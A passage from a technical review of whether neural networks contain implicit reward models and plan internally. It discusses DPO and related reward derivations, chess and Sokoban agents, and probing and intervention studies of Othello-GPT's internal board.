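r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with −V as the potential. They can be left out, because if the reward is τ log π(a|s), every soft value is 0 and π is the soft-optimal policy. Any policy that gives some probability to every action is therefore soft-optimal when the reward is τ times its own log probabilities. This is like rewarding an agent for whatever it does, except that actions the policy makes more probable get higher rewards.

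### Direct preference optimization

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences starts with people comparing pairs of replies. A separate reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

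Their method, DPO, treats a whole reply y to a prompt x as one action. The training objective for a prompt is then to maximise

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the problem from the last section with a different bonus. At the maximum, the expression in square brackets again has to be the same for every reply, and so can depend only on the prompt. If we call it V(x), the reward is

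r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(x)

Calculating V(x) would require a sum over all possible replies, but DPO never needs it. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Both replies answer the same prompt, so V(x) cancels.

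Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of reply 1 from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of reply 2 from 0.3 to 0.1. Leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of reply 1 is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.069, and that of reply 2 is 0.1 × log(1/3), or about −0.110. The difference is 0.179, which implies a probability of about 54% that people prefer reply 1. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the implied probability of the choice people made. If they chose reply 1, training has lowered the loss from 0.693, its value at even odds, to about 0.608.

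This reward depends on β and the reference model as well as the trained network, so someone who had only the trained model's weights could not calculate it. With β at 1, the same four probabilities would imply a preference of 86%. If the reference model had given reply 1 a probability of 0.5, that reply's reward would be −0.022 instead of 0.069, with no change to the trained model.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as a log ratio of this kind. The proof treats rewards as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

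"Implicit" here means only that no separate network outputs the reward. DPO's loss is calculated from the log ratios, so DPO trains this quantity directly, whereas Othello-GPT was not trained to output a board.

### Rewards for single tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, not a whole reply. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore applied the same reasoning to tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Without discounting, the equation for one token is

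β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we sum this over a reply, the values of the intermediate texts cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Comparing two replies then gives the same result as in the original DPO. The derivation assumes that both replies start from the same prompt, that no reward comes after the end of a reply, and that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for total reward.

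Rafailov and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function. A model's output head produces a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, so one can treat the logits as Q-values, calculate V from them and solve for the reward. The procedure works for any logits, so it would produce a reward function even for a network with random weights. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the resulting reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

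The probabilities also do not determine the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities there unchanged, but it raises the calculated value of the text so far by 5, lowers the reward of the previous token by 5 and raises the reward of any token that comes next by 5. The paper identifies this freedom to shift the logits with the potential in reward shaping. The training loss for next-token prediction depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the shift, and a value calculated from the logits may be unrelated to how good the text is.

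The token-level reading has some empirical support. Rafailov's group trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a job offer of 38k, they altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250k and the job was a management position. The token rewards identified both errors, although the training feedback had compared only whole summaries. The group describes this evidence as qualitative and calls for a larger study. Since each token reward compares two models' log probabilities, the example shows that training had changed the model's predictions at the relevant words.

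The derivation also implies that, for an optimal policy, searching for the most probable continuation is the same as searching for the one with the best reward and subsequent value. The researchers tested this with beam search, an external program that keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step. Keeping five partial replies raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-optimising a learned reward.

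### A reward from an ordinary language model

DPO requires human preferences and a reference model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that neither is necessary, because "a powerful generalist reward model is already latently present" in any language model trained by next-token prediction. They call this reward model the endogenous reward.

Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. One version of the method looks for the Q-function that maximises the following quantity, summed over everything the expert did:

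Q(s, a) − τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The second term is V(s), so by the soft-optimal equation the whole expression equals τ log π(a|s). The method therefore looks for Q-values that make the expert's actions as probable as possible. Next-token prediction looks for logits that make the tokens of the training text as probable as possible. If the expert is whoever wrote the text, the two problems have the same solutions. The reward for a token follows from the equation derived earlier, and over a whole reply the intermediate values cancel:

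total reward = τ log π(reply|prompt) + V(prompt)

The second term is the same for any two replies to one prompt, so the reply with the higher probability under the model gets the higher reward. The reward therefore depends heavily on length. A reply of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a log probability of about −10.5, so it gets a lower reward than a reply of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which has a log probability of about −6.9. The proofs assume that all replies are padded at the end to the same length.

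To connect this reward with quality, Li and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the condition as requiring near-optimal expert demonstrations. Ordinary text does not obviously meet this condition. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should contain information about the misconception but should not state it as true in half of its answers. If the false and true answers are equally common in the training text, a model that has learnt these frequencies gives them equal probability and therefore equal endogenous reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own reward may amplify its biases.

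Even under this assumption, the true reward cannot be recovered, because shaping leaves too many candidates. Li's group therefore proves a weaker result about comparisons. For any two replies of H tokens to the same prompt, the preference probability implied by the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most

τHε/2

where ε is the largest error in the model's log probability for any token in any context. With τ = 1 and replies of 100 tokens, an ε of 0.02 makes the bound equal to 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. The bound has content only for a model that matches the expert almost exactly everywhere.

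A second theorem gives upper limits on the model's shortfall before and after reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward. The limit for the original model grows with the square of the reply's length, while the limit for the trained model grows in proportion to the length. Because these are only upper limits, the theorem does not show that training will improve every model. The formula for the total reward implies that, without a penalty for changing the model, the best policy is to give the single most probable reply every time. The paper notes that a second round of training would therefore add nothing.

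In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the rewards. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for choosing the better of two replies, the endogenous reward picked the better reply 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no training. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but reached only 49.4% on the hardest pairs, no better than guessing. Three of the four trained reward models did worse on those pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already tuned to follow instructions, so the result does not show that training on ordinary text alone is enough. In another test, reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five sets of math problems from 33.0 to 38.8. Li's group calls these results initial.

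### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

If probabilities contained everything a reward model needs, a separate scoring head should bring little benefit. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with pairs of reward models built from the same language model. In each pair, the explicit model applied a linear head to the activations at the end of the reply, while the implicit model used DPO's log ratio. Both learnt from the same comparisons with the same loss, and differed only in how they computed the reward from the network.

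Earlier work had found that implicit reward models tend to do worse than explicit ones on new examples. One proposed explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them, because raising a reply's reward also raises its probability. Razin's group tested this explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. After training, the implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route.

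This is possible because the reward measures how much a reply's probability has changed from the reference model's. For correct replies to score higher than all incorrect ones by a margin δ, their combined probability need not rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. So if the reference model produces a correct route once in a billion attempts, the trained model can score correct routes above incorrect ones while producing a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

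Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit models' greater dependence on the particular words in the replies. Suppose, as a simplified case, that every reply is one token long and that training changes only the last layer, which holds separate weights for each token. If the chosen reply is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", training on that pair changes only the weights for those two tokens. The difference between the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stays at zero, so the model cannot rank them. An explicit model can rank them if the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", because its head scores the representation rather than the token.

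With longer replies, an implicit reward model can even learn to prefer paraphrases of the replies it was trained to reject. The researchers wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected by chance.

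The gap was smaller on realistic data, and in some tests it was reversed. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
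| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematical replies | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reliance on particular words does not explain the third row, where implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Razin's group expects that other factors also matter. The proofs assume that the network's internal representations stay fixed, but the experiments trained the whole network and still mostly showed the predicted pattern. Further tests ruled out the reference model and the use of activations from partway through the reply as other explanations for the gap.

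### Does the network compute the reward?

The paraphrase test makes it hard to say that a language model contains a single reward model. Two copies of one model, trained on the same comparisons, ranked the paraphrases in nearly opposite orders because one copy's reward came from a head on its activations and the other's came from its probabilities.

The derivations use only the policy's output probabilities. A lookup table that listed a language model's probability for every token after every text would give the same log-probability rewards without scoring any outcomes. A reward defined as a logarithm of the output also fails the emergent condition from the previous section, because it is a simple function of the output.

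A calculated reward can also change when the true reward does not. Suppose a soft-optimal agent in the four rooms has a temperature so low that its values are almost equal to those in the earlier table. Before the door closes, the log-probability reward for stepping from A to B is 0. Once the agent has adjusted to the closed door, it is 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, or about −0.139, because the agent now prefers the other route. Recovering the true reward from the policy would also require the agent's values, which the probabilities do not supply.

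Some later work nevertheless treats the derivation as a finding about how the network works. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof for logits and concludes that during pre-training a language model "implicitly constructs a reward function in its logit space", which characterises the logical consistency of the data. The proof shows that logits can serve as Q-values for the training text. It does not identify a step where the network calculates a reward or uses one to choose a token. The same argument would also apply to a model trained on inconsistent text, so it does not show that the reward characterises logical consistency.

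A network might still contain and use a reward model that partly determines its log probabilities. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations. An explicit reward model uses a linear head to compute a reward from its activations, but that head and the layers beneath it were trained to output a reward. A better test is whether a probe can find estimates of success in a network that was never trained to output a reward.

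## What behaviour alone can show

Researchers can look for planning by giving a network problems that seem to need it and watching what the network does, without examining its activations. They have done this mainly in chess and Sokoban, with networks that choose their moves without a search program. Such tests can rule out some explanations of good play, but very different computations can produce the same moves.

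### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict, from a chess position and a move, Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. Stockfish 16 is a leading chess engine that uses search. For the training data, they took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates.

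To play, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The value estimates are explicit because the network was trained to output them, and the program compares the moves outside the network. Any implicit planning would have to occur within a single forward pass, while the network predicts a number that Stockfish computed by searching.

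The system reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions that bots play on; people and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and bots may punish the system's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The Leela network they rated is convolutional and older than the one in Jenner's study.

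| System | Opponents on Lichess | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss's network, 270 million parameters | People | 2895 |
| Ruoss's network, 270 million parameters | Bots | 2299 |
| Leela, policy alone | Bots | 2224 |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search per move | Bots | 2620 |

Jenner and colleagues give a rating above 2600 for Leela's policy alone, which is about as high as the rating Ruoss's group measured for Leela with search. The networks differ, and the opponents may have differed too, so the two ratings do not show which network is stronger.

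These results are historical. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela transformer with 191 million parameters, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, cite a rating of 2374 for it when it plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network's policy won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings tend to be well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has evaluated the networks at classical time limits, where players have hours to think.

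Memorised positions cannot explain the strength of Ruoss's chess network, which solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. The network could still be using stored patterns, because it chooses each move in a puzzle separately and needs only a good estimate for the current position.

A system can play chess very well without keeping to a plan from one move to the next. When several wins were available, this network could start on one and switch to another at the next move, because it had no record of its earlier moves. The training scores were also partly responsible, since they gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. The network sometimes drew or even lost completely winning games this way, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when all of its top five moves looked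 winning.

How performance falls with solution length might be more informative. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network on forced checkmates of one to five moves, counting only the winning side's moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. Longer puzzles therefore gave the network more chances to fail, and the last column of the table corrects for this by dividing each result by the one above it. The correction assumes that after a correct first move, the rest of the puzzle is as hard as an ordinary puzzle of the remaining length.

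| Moves to checkmate | Whole solution correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network finds the first move less often as the mate gets longer. A network that could look only a few moves ahead would show this decline, but so would one that relied on patterns, because a longer mate allows more defences and is less likely to resemble anything familiar. Looking only at the network's top choice also misses some of what it computed, since the winning move was its second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

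Puzzle scores are not a good measure of general playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points. If solving puzzles depended on a general ability to plan, getting better at them should also have improved its play in games, unless the extra training damaged something else.

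### A model trained to write out its search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and made planning part of the training target. Its 2.7-billion-parameter transformer learnt to write as text the best moves in a position, a chance of winning for each, and the new position after a given move. The model's value function and transition model are therefore both explicit.

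The researchers then trained the model further on search trees written as text. They built the trees by using Stockfish to evaluate positions and expanding the five best moves, to a depth of up to three. The model could then write a tree of a requested depth and breadth in one response, with the right shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. It played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position, it first gave its highest value to a move to d6, but after writing out three continuations one step further, it chose the only winning move, a capture on g6.

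The model's output includes the alternatives and their values, so no one has to infer them from the quality of its moves. But the model was trained to produce them, so this result is no evidence that a network like Leela's learns to search within a forward pass.

### Sokoban and mistakes that cannot be undone

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions. It pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond has no wall or other box. It finishes the level when every box is on a target.

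The agent can only move a box by pushing it from behind, so it can never free a box from a corner. A box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall, and the level is lost if there is no free target along it. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but the agent can no longer finish the level if that box blocks the only passage to the other targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the recurrent design that the later Sokoban studies use. They trained it by reinforcement learning on up to 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 56% for a value iteration network, which has a built-in planning module.

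Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour. In their view, a planner should learn from little data, cope with unfamiliar situations and make good use of extra computation time. They asked whether a network that had learnt to copy a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner just because it lacks an explicit model.

The argument from data is that the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position, so an agent that plans with the rules should need fewer examples. After training on only 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer that runs once per action. The larger network also generalised better when both learned to imitate an expert's moves. Its advantage could therefore come from its size or design, whether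 or not it plans.

To test the networks in unfamiliar situations, the researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven. The larger network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. An earlier system that runs explicit simulations of the future had done worse, losing 34% in the same test, so coping with more boxes is an uncertain sign of planning. A network could also cope by using rules about single boxes, such as keeping them out of corners, because these work for any number of boxes.

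### More time to think

For the third test, Guez and colleagues held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. During these steps it received the same picture and its actions had no effect, but its hidden state kept changing. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the share it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without convolutions did not improve.

The researchers collected the medium levels by keeping those that a small network, with its memory erased at every step, had failed to solve in ten attempts. A quick response therefore tends to fail on these levels, and the gain may be smaller on ordinary ones.

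Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar effect in their network, with a gain of 4.7% from six extra thinking steps and a slight drop beyond sixteen. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels where placing the first box could block the rest, the agent pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early, but six thinking steps prevented the mistake.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walked in a small loop near the start of a level and came back to where it had been without moving a box. They call this pacing. The agent had no action for waiting, so pacing was a way to gain time.

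Pacing lowers the agent's return, because each step loses 0.1 and delays every later reward. Suppose that finishing a level has a discounted value of 6, getting stuck has a value of −3, and the agent has an even chance of success if it starts at once. Its expected return is then 1.5. A loop of four steps subtracts about 0.38 and multiplies the later return by 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, so it improves the expected return only if it raises the chance of success above 57%. Training should therefore discourage loops that do not help.

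The researchers tested whether the loops served as thinking time by holding the agent still instead. When they did this at the start of a level, 75% of the loops from the first five steps disappeared. When they did it in the middle of a level, for as many steps as a loop would have taken, 82% of those loops disappeared. In another experiment, they trained an agent that could also choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. It spent about as many steps in loops as before, counting standing still as a loop, but it stood still for more of those steps, so the purpose of the loops was evidently not to get somewhere.

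A measurement from inside the network is consistent with this. A probe predicts the agent's future box moves from the network's hidden state, and its predictions changed 60% faster during loops than at other times.

These experiments are good evidence that the agent computes something useful while it paces, but weaker evidence that it paces in order to think. An agent whose hidden state had not yet settled on a direction might wander until it did, and holding that agent still would also remove the loops. Training could preserve the wandering because it earns more reward when it succeeds, even if the agent does not represent a need for more time.

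### What the extra time rules out

A network that looked up a fixed action for each picture of the board would not improve when shown the same picture for longer. The improvement is therefore evidence against such a lookup table, in addition to the argument from the table's size. It also shows that the hidden state carries useful results of computation from one step to the next.

Better performance with more rounds of computation does not show what a network computes in those rounds. Suppose a network only matches boxes to targets and does not represent future pushes. It starts by giving each box the nearest target, then in every round changes one match that conflicts with another. With more rounds it would resolve more conflicts and solve more levels, and it would improve most on complicated ones.

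Bush and colleagues ask the same question about these agents, which behave as though they plan but might rely on complex learned heuristics. They note that the agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero runs an explicit tree search. So performance alone is a poor guide to which system is searching.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with A*, a route-finding algorithm. If the network searched in a similar way, extra time should help most on the levels where A* examines the most positions, but they found no such correlation. This counts against a search that resembles A*, though a search with better heuristics could examine far fewer positions. They consider their evidence compatible both with search and with gradual refinement of a single plan.

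### Changing the rules or the goal

A change that makes old habits unreliable, like the closed door in the four rooms, should be more informative than another success on familiar problems. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a 270-million-parameter network trained to predict Stockfish's best move and then tested on positions unlike any in its training data. The training data excluded, for example, every position with three white queens, which can occur only after a pawn promotes. On puzzles with such positions, 99.6% of the network's moves were legal, and it completely solved 54.7% of the puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network had learnt the rules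 of piece movement well enough to apply them to strange boards, but its judgement of good moves did not transfer as far.

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless. The network finished third of six in a tournament of ordinary chess against weakened versions of Stockfish, but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and play worse after the shuffle, while Stockfish searches as before. If so, the drop against Stockfish is evidence that the network depended on patterns from ordinary chess.

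The evidence about Ruoss's stronger network is mixed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes it as falling close to amateur level in Chess960. But in a tournament run by Schultz and colleagues, it still finished above a version of Stockfish that they rate at 2788 in ordinary chess, although its lead shrank from 145 points to 67.

Horde is a chess variant that also changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network from Mészáros and colleagues came last in a Horde tournament, winning 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. The network's input did not specify the goal, so this result does not show that it cannot plan for a new one. Even a perfect planner that still aimed for checkmate would have no king to attack as Black. The 76 wins do not show that the network adopted the new goal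 either, because capturing pieces generally helps in ordinary chess too.

A fairer test would give the network the new rule or goal in a form it has already learnt to use. For example, researchers could train a Sokoban agent on some levels with one-way doors and on others where each box must reach a target of its own colour, then test it on levels with both. An agent that plans with an accurate model of each rule could combine them without further training, while one that relies on habits learnt from either kind of level would often get a box stuck. General heuristics might still combine well by luck, so the evidence would be stronger if reversing a single door, many pushes away, changed the agent's first push in exactly those cases where the original push would now make the level unsolvable. Researchers have tried a similar test on Leela using composed chess problems, which keep the usual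 rules but present positions where familiar patterns mislead.

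## Othello-GPT: an internal board, and whether it amounts to planning

Othello-GPT is never shown a board, but researchers have found a representation of one in its activations, and they can change which moves the network predicts by editing that representation. This is some of the clearest evidence that a network can learn a model of the process behind its training sequences. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the most studied version was trained on random moves, and knowing which moves are good does not help to predict random ones.

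### The game and the two training sets

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone with only the list of moves must work out the effects of all of them to know which moves are legal.

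The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. Nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4. For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

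The researchers tested whether the network had memorised games by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

### Reading the board and changing it

Kenneth Li's group trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. Even random weights pass on some information about which squares are occupied, so the untrained network is a better baseline than chance.

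A probe with a hidden layer can do some of the calculation itself, which leaves some doubt about what the network represents. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by using a linear probe and labelling each square as the mover's, the opponent's or empty. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. With these labels, the probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game.

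The two ways of labelling carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is the mover's and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. A weighted sum cannot express this rule, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which would explain why only the more complex probes worked at first.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with summaries of the game that leave out all the flips. The most detailed summary records who played on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. These baselines help show whether the network learned the board or whether it could be read just as simply from the input. The paper concludes that the claim that the network has a world model holds most strongly when the labels are relative to the player to move. It also tests the network just after a missed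 turn, which the list of moves does not mark. The top prediction was still legal 98.67% of the time, compared with 99.94% overall.

To test whether the network uses this board, Kenneth Li's group adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. Nanda's group repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction to the activations.

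| Change to the internal board | Test cases | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, by gradient descent | 1,000 positions that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, by gradient descent | 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes owner, by adding a direction | 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
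| One disc disappears, by adding a direction | 1,000 | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so a wrong move counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 errors means one wrong move in about 17 positions. The second row is especially strong evidence because those positions cannot have appeared in training, so the network cannot have memorised which moves are legal in them.

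Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. When they subtracted it for one flipped disc, the network's predictions shifted toward the board on which that disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 without the edit. This is the closest the Othello experiments come to finding a transition model. But these flips result from a move already in the input. To look ahead, the network would have to work out what a move not yet played would flip, and this experiment did not test that.

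### A board the network does not use

In most of these experiments, decoding and intervention agree, but Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found an exception in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT on random games, down to one with a single layer and a single attention head. Even this network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe was right on 90.8% of squares.

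For the intervention, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They ran the network on the game with the second move, then changed its activations so that the probe decoded the board produced by the first. If the network used this board, its scores for the following move should have moved closer to those it gives after the first move. This happened in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, most clearly early in the game. A network with four layers and one head behaved like the eight-layer network, but the edit did not have this effect in the one-layer network.

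The one-layer network must rely on something other than an internal board to choose its moves, perhaps on which squares tend to be playable once certain others are occupied. Someone with only the probe results would have concluded that all three networks use an internal board to choose their moves.

The position of the edit may explain the result. After a network's last layer, only the output head remains, and it can do little more than compute weighted sums. A move is legal only if the square is empty, the next one holds an opposing disc, and one of the mover's own discs lies beyond. A weighted sum cannot check that all three conditions hold together, so in a one-layer network, a board that first appears after that layer comes too late to be of much use. Hazineh and colleagues found something similar in the eight-layer network. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted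 moves, even though the probe was 99.5% accurate there. A failed intervention therefore shows that the network does not use the information at that point, but the network may have used it earlier.

### Other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Models other than the original small transformer can therefore learn the rules from move lists.

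Their evidence about internal boards is less direct. They looked for a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's and measured how similar the results were, rather than training probes for the squares. Similarity scores for pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. However, these models had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions in roughly 27% to 38% of synthetic positions, so an accurate shared board can hardly explain their similarity. Models that represent the same move lists in similar ways might also score highly.

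Yuan and Søgaard also tested longer-term planning by asking the models for two moves at a time. For models trained on all the synthetic games, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The test checks only whether the moves are legal, so a model could pass it by choosing a first move, updating the board, and only then considering the second.

### One algorithm or many small rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network computes its internal board by combining many rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, one neuron becomes active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "opponent's". The rule ignores the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. It also applies only to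 those squares, although the same pattern can occur all over the board.

The group found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 disc patterns that can make a particular move legal, and for three-quarters of them, a single neuron in the later layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such neurons outside the last layer, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only about 1.5% on average. Each neuron therefore contributes little, as expected if many rules combine to produce the answer. The group's best guess is that the network has no single compact algorithm, though they could not rule out that it has one alongside these rules.

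One reply to this argument is that a transformer's architecture keeps it from easily updating a board one move at a time, as people do. It finishes the board for move 20 only in its later layers, and the early layers that process move 21 cannot use that result. Nanda's group notes that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, one for each move of a full game. With only eight, the network has to estimate the effects of many moves in parallel, and a large set of approximate rules may be close to the best solution available. Another reply is to look for grokking, in which a network that has memorised examples or collected partial rules switches to a general method as training continues.

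The network also appears to have more than one way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the whole internal board was correct with the first layer where the legal moves were correct. From about move 30 onward, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simple cue may be enough. The network still used the board in these late positions, since editing it changed the predictions with an average of only 0.11 errors.

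A network that uses local rules can still have a world model, because the definition by Li and colleagues allows a world model to explain only part of the network's behaviour. The dispute is about how the network computes and uses the board, and neither side's account involves future moves.

Later work has looked for the rules of Othello in the network, as well as the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, playing where no discs are trapped, and playing where only the other player legally could. They also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next. This method ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper leaves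 open whether these signals affect what the network does.

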